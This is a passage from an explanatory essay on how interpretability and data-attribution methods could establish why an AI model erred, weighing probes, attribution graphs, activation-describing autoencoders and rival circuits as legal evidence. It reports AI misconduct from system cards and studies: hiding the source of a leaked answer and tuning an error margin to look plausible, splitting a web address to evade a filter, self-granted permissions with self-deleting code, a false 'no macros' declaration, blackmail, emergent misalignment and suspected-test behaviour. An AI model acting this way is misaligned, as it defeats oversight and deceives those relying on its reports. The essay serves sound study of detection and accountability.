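Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effect of removing a feature. They ranked pairs of features by how strongly the first influenced the second in the graph, and compared this with the actual effect on the second of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also made matching edits in the stand-in and the original model. The two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. The graphs are therefore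 useful for finding features that may matter, but researchers still need to test those features directly.

Even the standard example leaves much unexplained. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* re-examined two circuits for questions about capitals, and its simplified graphs had an average "replacement score" of 0.53. This means that roughly half of the influence from prompt to answer ran entirely through features that the graphs kept, while the rest passed through correction terms or pruned parts. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly explained steps, averaged 0.83.

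The original graphs leave out three things that could matter a lot in an investigation. One is why the model drew on one word instead of another, because the graphs take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered B because of features active on option B, but not how it had identified the right date. If the dosing model had copied a number from the wrong line of the patient's notes, a graph with the same gap would show that the model used that number but not why it read that line.

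They also contain correction terms that nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware, using misspelled words and random capitals, it refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was a correction term. The stand-in works worst on unusual text, which may be the kind of text that triggers a failure.

Finally, the graphs normally show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. When the model invents an answer, the important fact may be that those features were inactive. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they have to guess which of the millions to include.

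Later work has filled some of these gaps. Kamath and colleagues broke attention down into pairs of features, one at the attending word and one at the word it attends to. In the date question, they found that the relevant attention heads favoured words carrying a "correct answer" feature. When they moved that feature to a wrong option, the model chose that option. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) introduced another method, ACC++, which traces circuits for individual prompts by explaining why heads attend where they do.

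Arora and colleagues trace the model's own neurons instead of using a stand-in. They treat the model's more complicated operations as simple multiplications for the given prompt, and keep the neurons whose contribution exceeds a threshold. An opponent can't argue that the resulting graph describes a different network, but can still question the simplification.

Better tools also make it easier to produce explanations that are convincing but may be wrong. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a response to the Jacobian lens work, accepts that the lens is finding something significant but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after seeing the results. Before running a test, researchers can reduce this risk by writing down each feature's label and the effect they expect from removing it. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this by choosing their labels and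 groups before they measured the effects.

### Causes in the training data

None of these methods explains why the model developed a feature. In the dosing case, scanners had turned "mgm" into "gm" in many old prescriptions. The direct test is to train the model again without those prescriptions and see whether it still confuses the units. But training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, and two runs on the same data can give different results because training involves chance. Researchers therefore usually retrain a smaller model, repeat only the last stage of training, or estimate the effect of removing the data without retraining.

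Barez and colleagues survey several ways to estimate how training data influenced an output. The simplest is to search the training data for passages that match the output word for word. A match shows where the model could have learned the text, but the model might have produced the same words without that passage, especially if the words are common.

An influence estimate comes closer to a causal claim. It approximates how a small increase in the weight given to one training example z would change an output score f, such as the log-probability of "grams":

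influence of z on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on the example depends on its weights, ∇f describes how the output depends on them, and H measures the curvature of the overall training error, which affects how far the weights would move. A large positive value means the example made the output more likely. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic calculated these estimates for models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that the influence on typical outputs was spread over many documents, so these outputs didn't come from memorising a handful.

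That makes it harder for a claimant to blame a particular document. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that for neural networks the estimates are also a poor guide to what full retraining without an example would produce, though they are a better guide to how the existing model would shift if training put slightly different weight on that example. In the dosing case, a high score for the old prescriptions would be a good reason to run a retraining experiment on them, but it wouldn't replace the experiment.

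Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, takes little enough computing power that researchers can run controlled experiments. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The model then became malicious on topics unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class. So the effect depended on the code harming a user who hadn't asked for it.

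In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on various kinds of bad data, and picked out features that had become more active. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behaviour.

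These experiments intervene at each step to connect a change in the training data to a feature, and the feature to a behaviour. They also support quite a strong claim about individual answers. If a misaligned answer has a 20% chance after fine-tuning and almost none before, the formula for the probability of necessity gives a minimum close to 100%, so almost none of the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers would have occurred without the fine-tuning. This could matter in a lawsuit when one company builds a model and another fine-tunes it.

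The evidence that the toxic persona feature caused any single answer is weaker. The researchers measured how often misaligned answers occurred over a set of questions, and other features also contributed. To show that the feature caused a particular answer, someone would have to suppress it on that prompt. The results also don't show which of the thousands of training examples mattered most.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar chain in the opposite direction. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without being interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active in those situations, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

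### What each method can support

The table applies these methods to the patient's wrong dose. The claims assume that each experiment supports the explanation being tested.

| Method | Access needed | Strongest claim about this dose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the note and resample | The same model version | "mgm" was probably necessary for the error | How the abbreviation had its effect |
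| Resample from partway through the reasoning | The full reasoning and a way to restart it | Without this sentence, the error would have been less likely | Influences that the model didn't write down |
| Activation patching | Weights | A difference between two notes affected the answer through this location | What the activations there represent |
| Steering | Weights | This direction can make the model write grams on this note | Whether it did so in the original run |
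| Removing a feature from the original run | Weights and the exact input | The model wouldn't have written grams in this run without it | Whether the feature's label is right |
| Attribution graph alone | Weights and usually a trained stand-in | These features are plausible suspects | Whether the original model used them |
| Attribution graph, then removal or swapping | The same, plus the exact input | These steps affected the answer | Other paths, and anything the graph omits |
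| Influence estimate | Weights and training data | These prescriptions are plausible suspects | What retraining without them would do |
| Retraining | Training data, code and computing power | Without these prescriptions, this error would have been less likely | Which single document mattered |

The patient may need only the result in the first row, which requires the least access. The developer is much better placed to produce the other results.

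### When the output is an hour of work

Explaining why an AI agent deleted the wrong files is harder than explaining why a model produced one word. The agent may have taken hundreds of steps, and its final command may be the least informative, because the deletion could have been almost certain by then. Investigators first have to find out when the deletion became likely.

Resampling can do this if the investigators can recreate the agent's working environment. Suppose a run has 500 steps. Restarting it 100 times from every step would take 50,000 reruns, but starting in the middle takes far fewer. If the agent deletes the files in fewer than half of the reruns from step 250, the investigators try step 375, and otherwise they try step 125. After about nine rounds, or 900 reruns, they will have found a step at which the chance of deletion rises past 50%.

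That step may be an obvious turning point, such as a plan to clear out a folder that the agent has misidentified. But if the risk rose gradually, as it did with the hints in multiple-choice questions, the step that took it from 49% to 51% contributed no more than the steps around it. The agent may also return to a bad plan after an investigator deletes it, so a fair test has to keep the plan out of the rest of the run.

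Researchers who look inside the model also have to choose where to look. An attribution graph normally explains one token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in the reasoning and combines the results into a graph for a whole sentence, which is a step towards explaining longer outputs. But researchers still have to decide which sentences to trace, and the connections between those sentences pass through text that the model generated and then took as input.

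Removing a feature throughout the run can also make the result hard to interpret. The edit might change the agent's first command, and then the files it opens, until it is doing a different task. If it never deletes anything, the feature may have caused the decision to delete, or the edit may have kept the agent from reaching the folder. To distinguish these possibilities, investigators can replay the original run up to the decision and remove the feature only there. This would show whether the decision depended on the feature at that moment, but not whether the feature had helped bring the agent to that point.

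## Evidence from reading the model's reasoning and internal state

An investigator can't intervene at every step of an hour-long run, so someone usually reads through it first to decide where to intervene. Reading takes far less work than intervening but gives weaker evidence of cause. It can show what a model wrote or represented when it acted without showing whether that affected what it did.

### What the model wrote down

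Anyone who has the full log can read a model's chain of thought without special tools, and what it contains can be damning. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's tests, describes one such case. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but a search that was accidentally too broad returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning in its chain of thought that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

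Often, though, the reasoning leaves out something important. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the text, and unfaithful if the prompt affects it through a shortcut that bypasses the text. Researchers can look for shortcuts by planting hints towards a wrong answer, as in the multiple-choice experiments. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models relied on such a hint, the rate at which they mentioned it was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result as part of extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

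A model's failure to mention an influence therefore proves little. Suppose an investigator thinks a hint is as likely to have affected an answer as not. If the model mentions 20% of the hints that affect its answers and none of the others, finding no mention lowers the probability that the hint had an effect only from 50% to 44%. A mention is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In the blackmail experiments, the models wrote about their own survival, but deleting those lines hardly changed what they did.

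These figures may not apply to harder work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning matters, and a model that needs several pages to solve a problem is less able to take a shortcut. The type of hint may matter too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier finding that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but the earlier work tested only hints that appeal to a user's opinion.

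Models can also control what they write in their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute told several models to follow restrictions on their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 complied 64% of the time, Mythos Preview 78% and Claude Opus 4.8 30%. This ability isn't evidence that models habitually hide things, but it weakens the argument that a model with a bad motive would have written the motive down.

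An investigator should also compare the reasoning with the actions. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was told not to access the internet directly, and a filter rejected its first attempt. It wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, but its next command split the web address into fragments, an obvious way to get past the filter. The command was readable in the log and was more revealing than the reasoning.

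### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In the dosing case, researchers could collect thousands of notes, record the activations at each dose, and label them "grams" or "milligrams". The usual probe then calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation. Training chooses the list of weights w and the constant b so that grams score high and milligrams score low. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on notes that it didn't see in training, and can then apply it to the patient's note.

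A probe can also be accurate because it has memorised its training examples. An activation contains thousands of numbers, enough for even a simple classifier to do this. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. Researchers give each word one of two labels at random and train a second probe to predict them. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so the second probe can only memorise them. If the real probe is right 95% of the time and the control probe 90%, the result is weak evidence about the model. If the control probe is right only 55% of the time, the activations probably do carry the information.

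Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger a false alarm, and the probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses will produce about 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. The researchers considered the probe's performance too weak for a robust defence against deception.

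A probe can also go out of date. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small models fell to nearly chance accuracy after 1,500 more training steps, although the information was still in the models. A mathematical realignment restored the probes. An expert who applies last year's probe to this year's version of a model should have to show that someone has recalibrated the probe.

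Even an accurate, up-to-date probe doesn't show whether the model used the information detected. The "Spanish" direction, for example, was active during tasks that didn't depend on it. Information that the model does use may also make the action under investigation less likely. When a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change, it lacked the necessary credentials and searched for them in the computer's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

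When Anthropic amplified this feature, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the search, because the model did the task by ordinary means and never considered looking in memory. The feature seems both to make the model consider the risky idea and to carry a warning about it. Reading the feature alone could not have shown which effect was stronger.

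### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

A probe finds only what researchers train it to find, while sparse autoencoders produce a long list of candidate features without anyone choosing the concepts first. Researchers hoped these features would also make better detectors.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this hope in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Plain probes beat detectors built from sparse autoencoder features, including on types of prompt that were missing from the training data. The team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The task had a known target and labelled examples, which are the conditions where a probe should do best.

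Anthropic's monitoring has since moved the same way. For Mythos Preview, it picked out autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and checked samples of training transcripts for them. For Mythos 5, two months later, it ran trained probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. Sparse autoencoders are still useful when researchers don't know what to look for. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature this way. But failing to find a feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Anthropic couldn't find a feature for Mythos 5's awareness of being graded, although other methods detected that awareness. It suspected that its autoencoders hadn't learned the concept or that its labelling had missed it.

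### Where feature labels come from

The features a sparse autoencoder finds come without labels. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. If they are all about prescriptions in grams, the label might be "grams".

OpenAI researchers introduced a way of scoring such labels in 2023, using the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. One copy of GPT-4 wrote a label for a neuron. Another used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be at each word of some new text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activity, with 1 as a perfect match. The researchers labelled all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8. Another method, common since then, requires less computation. A language model is given the label and a mixture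 of passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature.

Both methods test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, but neither tests what the feature does. Features taken from networks with random weights can also score highly. Labels are often based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so they may describe weaker activity badly. If the "grams" feature was only faintly active on the patient's note, the label needs testing on other notes where the feature is equally faint.

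Labels that describe emotions or motives need particular care in court. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered doing this. This is direct evidence that the activations resembled those for passages about guilt, but a jury might take it as a confession. An expert could check whether the feature is equally active when the model reads about someone else's guilt, or when it empties files with permission.

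Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it used features to monitor training. It flagged a transcript if a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, so even ordinary transcripts would have produced some flags. It then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the feature's concept or writing fiction about it.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

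In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs instead of short labels (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, ‖h − ĥ‖², the same reconstruction error as in a sparse autoencoder. The finished systems' reconstructions captured 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in activations, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

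A description can score well without being true or even readable. Without initial training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary text and few conversations between a user and an assistant.

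They also checked whether the two copies were using a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests the reconstructor relied on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The best evidence for the method comes from cases in which researchers checked a reading by other means. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 planned its rhymes much as the smaller Haiku had, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

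In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples support the researchers' suspicion, but retraining the model without them would test it directly.

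The researchers also had an AI auditor investigate the model that Anthropic had trained to please flawed scoring systems, the one that puts chocolate in recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had the new tool but no access to the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The new tool helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts to find a motive that Anthropic had planted.

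### Confident details that aren't there

The descriptions often include invented details. One description for the rabbit poem quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's general theme was more reliable than its names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true.

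*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. When the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave several names, all wrong. Yet the descriptions clearly contained information, because another language model, shown only a description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time.

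The 76–93% figure probably overstates how often the descriptions misread the activations. A model may represent something that isn't in the text, such as a rhyme it hasn't written yet, and a correct description of that plan could count as unsupported. But investigators mostly want to learn about thoughts that aren't in the text, and they can't check claims about those thoughts against the text.

More training does not reliably help either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved.

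Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this follows from how the descriptions are scored. A description can contain enough information to pick out the right activation while being wrong about what the activation does, just as the nickname "Tiny" may identify a very tall man to his friends. Dingeto tested this by changing one specific claim at a time in a released system's descriptions and rerunning the reconstructor. The change made a clear difference for only about 2% of claims. Dingeto treats this figure as a minimum because the test isn't very sensitive, but a good overall score evidently provides little support for any one sentence in a description.

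### Signs that a model suspects a test

The most important readings so far concern safety tests. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Some models write this suspicion down, as Mythos 5 did in a simulated clinic where a system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. It called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out what the correct behaviour would be.

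Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions that Opus 4.6 hadn't written down by taking 50 random tokens from each transcript and counting the transcript if even one description referred to an evaluation. Nobody can directly observe what a model suspects, so they changed things that should affect its suspicions. Adding a "test" direction to the activations made such descriptions more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic reduced the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

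Readings for Mythos Preview came from an earlier version of this method. The rates for the two models depend heavily on what Anthropic counted:

| Model and setting | Unit | Share with signs of suspecting a test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, test of destructive coding | Transcript | 16% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified coding problems | Transcript | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, real use of Claude.ai | Transcript | Under 1% |
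| Opus 4.6, real coding sessions at Anthropic | Transcript | 4% (2 of 50, both about designing tests) |
| Mythos Preview, simulated safety audits | Turn | 7.6%, including written suspicions |
| Mythos Preview, same audits | Conversation | About 29%, unwritten suspicions only |
| Mythos Preview, real coding sessions at Anthropic | Turn | About 0.3% (7 of roughly 2,700) |

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported the 29% figure. It is higher than the 7.6% mainly because one suspicious turn is enough for a whole conversation to count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their measure is useful for comparing settings but isn't calibrated as a probability, so neither number is the probability that the model believed it was in a test. On the blackmail test, the measure found fewer suspicions than the model had written down, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens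 can easily miss a short remark.

The Mythos Preview card also contains readings that suggest concealment. An early version of the model found a way to give itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and wrote the code to delete itself after running. It wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, but the verbaliser described a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features related to manipulation were active. In another episode, the model used macros after a user had forbidden them, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model had never mentioned in writing.

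Two methods agreed in the first episode, which makes the reading more credible. But in the macro episode, Anthropic didn't test whether the model's awareness of a grader had affected what it did. The false declaration is in the script, so the internal reading matters only for explaining why the model made it.

### When a suspicion counts as evidence about one action

Another of Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5 shows how much is missing from this kind of evidence. The test began with a partly written reply in which the model was reading out a fictitious "breach manual". Mythos 5 continued briefly, then stopped and refused. It didn't mention a test, but the verbaliser produced lines such as "My best guess is you're testing whether I'll comply". Anthropic said it couldn't determine whether this suspicion had contributed to the refusal, which a regulator might want to know.

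The regulator should first ask how many activations the investigators read before they found these lines. If the verbaliser wrongly mentions a test for one activation in 1,000, and the errors are independent, someone who reads 50 activations has a 5% chance of finding a false mention. With 300 the chance is 26%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Investigators should therefore decide in advance which tokens to read and how many mentions will count. For its main measurements on Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 300 activations and used the share for which the verbaliser mentioned a test. That share doesn't rise just because someone reads more activations.

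The timing of a reading also affects what it can show. In one experiment, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. Readings taken after Mythos 5 began to refuse would be similarly weak evidence of why it refused.

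Ordinary coding sessions are a poor control for a request about hacking, because such requests often appear in discussions of safety tests and the verbaliser may associate the two. Anthropic warns that false readings may be more common in high-stakes real use than in its coding sessions. A better control would use the same manual in settings designed to look real. Suppose the verbaliser mentions a test in 60% of the obvious tests and 20% of the realistic versions, and assume the model suspects a test in all of the obvious tests and none of the realistic versions. A mention of a test would then triple the odds that the model suspects one. A regulator who had put the chance at 50% would raise it to 75%, but one who had put it at 10% would raise it to only 25%.

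A second method could help, but the available ones don't agree well. Anthropic compared verbaliser readings of Mythos 5 with probes and with the model's answers when it was asked afterwards whether a transcript was a test. All three measures tended to be higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they were only weakly correlated across transcripts. They may be measuring different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy.

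Even if the model did suspect a test, investigators would still have to intervene to find out whether that led it to refuse. They could restart the run just before the refusal, suppress the "test" direction, and compare the results with unedited runs and with runs in which they suppress an unrelated direction by the same amount. When Anthropic suppressed such directions in Mythos 5 across many scenarios, several kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly. The edits may also have had other effects, since outside researchers found that one of these directions may affect how friendly and conversational a model is.

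Suppose the model refuses in 90% of the unedited runs, 90% of those with the unrelated edit, and 60% of those with the suspicion suppressed. If the edit removed only the suspicion, then the suspicion makes refusals more common. But by the formula for the probability of necessity, the chance that this particular refusal depended on the suspicion is between 33% and 44%, so a claimant who had to prove that it did on the balance of probabilities would lose. The same experiment would alarm someone deciding whether to release the model, because it suggests that a model that refuses 90% of the time in tests might refuse only 60% of the time in real use.

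## Why rival explanations can fit the same evidence

Suppose two experts testify about why a model got a patient's dose wrong. The patient's expert says the model misread "mgm" as grams. The developer's expert says the model copied "grams" from the patient's medication list, where the hospital had entered it by mistake. Each expert has found a circuit in the model, disabled it and watched the error disappear. Both may have worked carefully and still disagree, because the same evidence can fit more than one explanation.

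A question about a model is identifiable if the available evidence singles out one answer. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well and can't be told apart with the available tests. Better tests can distinguish between them. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, but anyone with a magnet can tell which is which.

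### A small example

Suppose a program flags a prescription when exactly one of two people, the doctor and the pharmacist, has signed it. It might check that at least one person has signed and then rule out the case where both have. Or it might look for the doctor's signature alone or the pharmacist's alone. The middle columns show the steps each method would use:

| Who signed | At least one? | Both? | Doctor only? | Pharmacist only? | Flag |
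|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | No | No | No |
| Doctor | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pharmacist | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Both methods give the right answer every time, so nobody can tell from the flags which one the program uses. Only one method has a step for "both", so looking inside should help, but if the program is a neural network, someone has to decide what the number representing a neuron's activity means. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when nobody has signed, 1 when one person has and 2 when both have. The neuron means "at least one" if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as a yes, and "both" if the cut-off is 1.5.

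Computer scientists call this function XOR. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute it. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively, and the main example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output.

The researchers first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. A circuit passed if it always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each passing circuit's neurons as logical steps such as "and" or "or", and accepted a reading if the activity of every neuron matched its supposed step. They found 85 circuits that passed, with an average of about 536 accepted readings each.

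They also worked in the other direction, starting from a logical formula and looking for neurons that carried out its steps. To test a match, they used activation patching and checked whether the output changed exactly as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So even a perfect score on an intervention test didn't single out one explanation.

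When the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. Some of these explanations may differ by only one unimportant connection. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so the counts from these tiny networks may not be a good guide to them.

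### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't try every circuit in a language model, but they can look for rivals to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. After finding one circuit for this task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

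The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Each circuit chose the right name every time on its own. Removing either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. Two experts in court could therefore each present a different circuit and show that it is enough for the task and that the model fails without it.

A single answer can also have rival causes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the unstated middle step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question, in this case who the main character is. In 28 cases, this made the model rank the middle step above the right answer.

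Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence was lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the line between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, investigators may find it easier to identify the cause of a confident mistake than of a borderline one.

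Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how setting neurons to zero can mislead. In a smaller model, 12 neurons had nearly the same activity for every question, so replacing their activity with values from questions about other cities did almost nothing. Yet setting them to zero weakened the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The zeroing test alone made the 12 neurons seem to contain information about the particular city. An expert who zeroes a group of "grams" neurons should also try giving them the values they had on notes the model read correctly.

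The explanation also depends on the analyst's choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task again, varying seven choices that anyone searching for a circuit has to make and using only settings from published software. A fixed rule turned each of the 7,561 results into a statement of the circuit's location and size that a company might file with European regulators. Two randomly chosen results gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones.

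Much of this disagreement was about circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the search was finding some real structure, but two competent analysts could still easily contradict each other.

Some of these differences may be superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes 75 circuits for a copying task, extracted from five models using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections but worked on each other's words, and in the four larger models a shared core did at least 99% as well as the full circuits. The researchers also trained small models to follow either of two known rules, and their tests detected the difference.

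Mahale found the opposite, that the circuits barely agreed on which examples they got right. A third of those circuits had only ten connections, though, and did little better than guessing. Their small size can't fully explain the disagreement, since agreement beyond chance was also low among the larger circuits. But two experts who point to different connections may sometimes be describing the same cause.

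### How tests inside a model can mislead

Backup components can hide a real cause by doing its job when it is silenced. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues silenced the attention heads in GPT-2 that supply the right name in the Mary-and-John task, and other heads that had been mostly inactive took over. A year later, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a similar pattern and named it the Hydra effect. Chen and colleagues argue that backups can't explain their rival circuits, because each circuit supports the task during normal operation. I'm not fully convinced, because running one circuit alone means switching off nearly everything else, which is the kind of damage that activates backups.

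Patching can produce the opposite mistake and make something irrelevant look like the cause, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. Suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for notes in grams and 0 for notes in milligrams, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is a dormant pathway. It is 0 for every ordinary note, so it normally doesn't affect the answer, but if it rose, the model would write grams.

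A grams note then gives (1, 0) and a milligrams note gives (0, 0). If an expert patches along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally, the milligrams note becomes (0.5, 0.5). The second number has risen, so the model writes grams, and the expert seems to have found the cause. An opposing expert can expose the mistake by patching each number separately, which doesn't change what the model writes. The diagonal patch also gives the second number a value it never has on an ordinary note.

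Features found with sparse autoencoders can also change when someone retrains the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting point and found that just 30% of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B appeared both times. Some features that didn't reappear still had convincing labels. One, in a smaller model, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

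Later work suggests that the features people most want to use are more reliable than this. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the others. The most stable features carried most of the information that mattered for predicting text. The unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Together, the unstable features covered much the same set of directions each time, but each autoencoder divided that set differently. An expert who relies on a "grams" feature could retrain the autoencoder several times and report how often the feature reappears.

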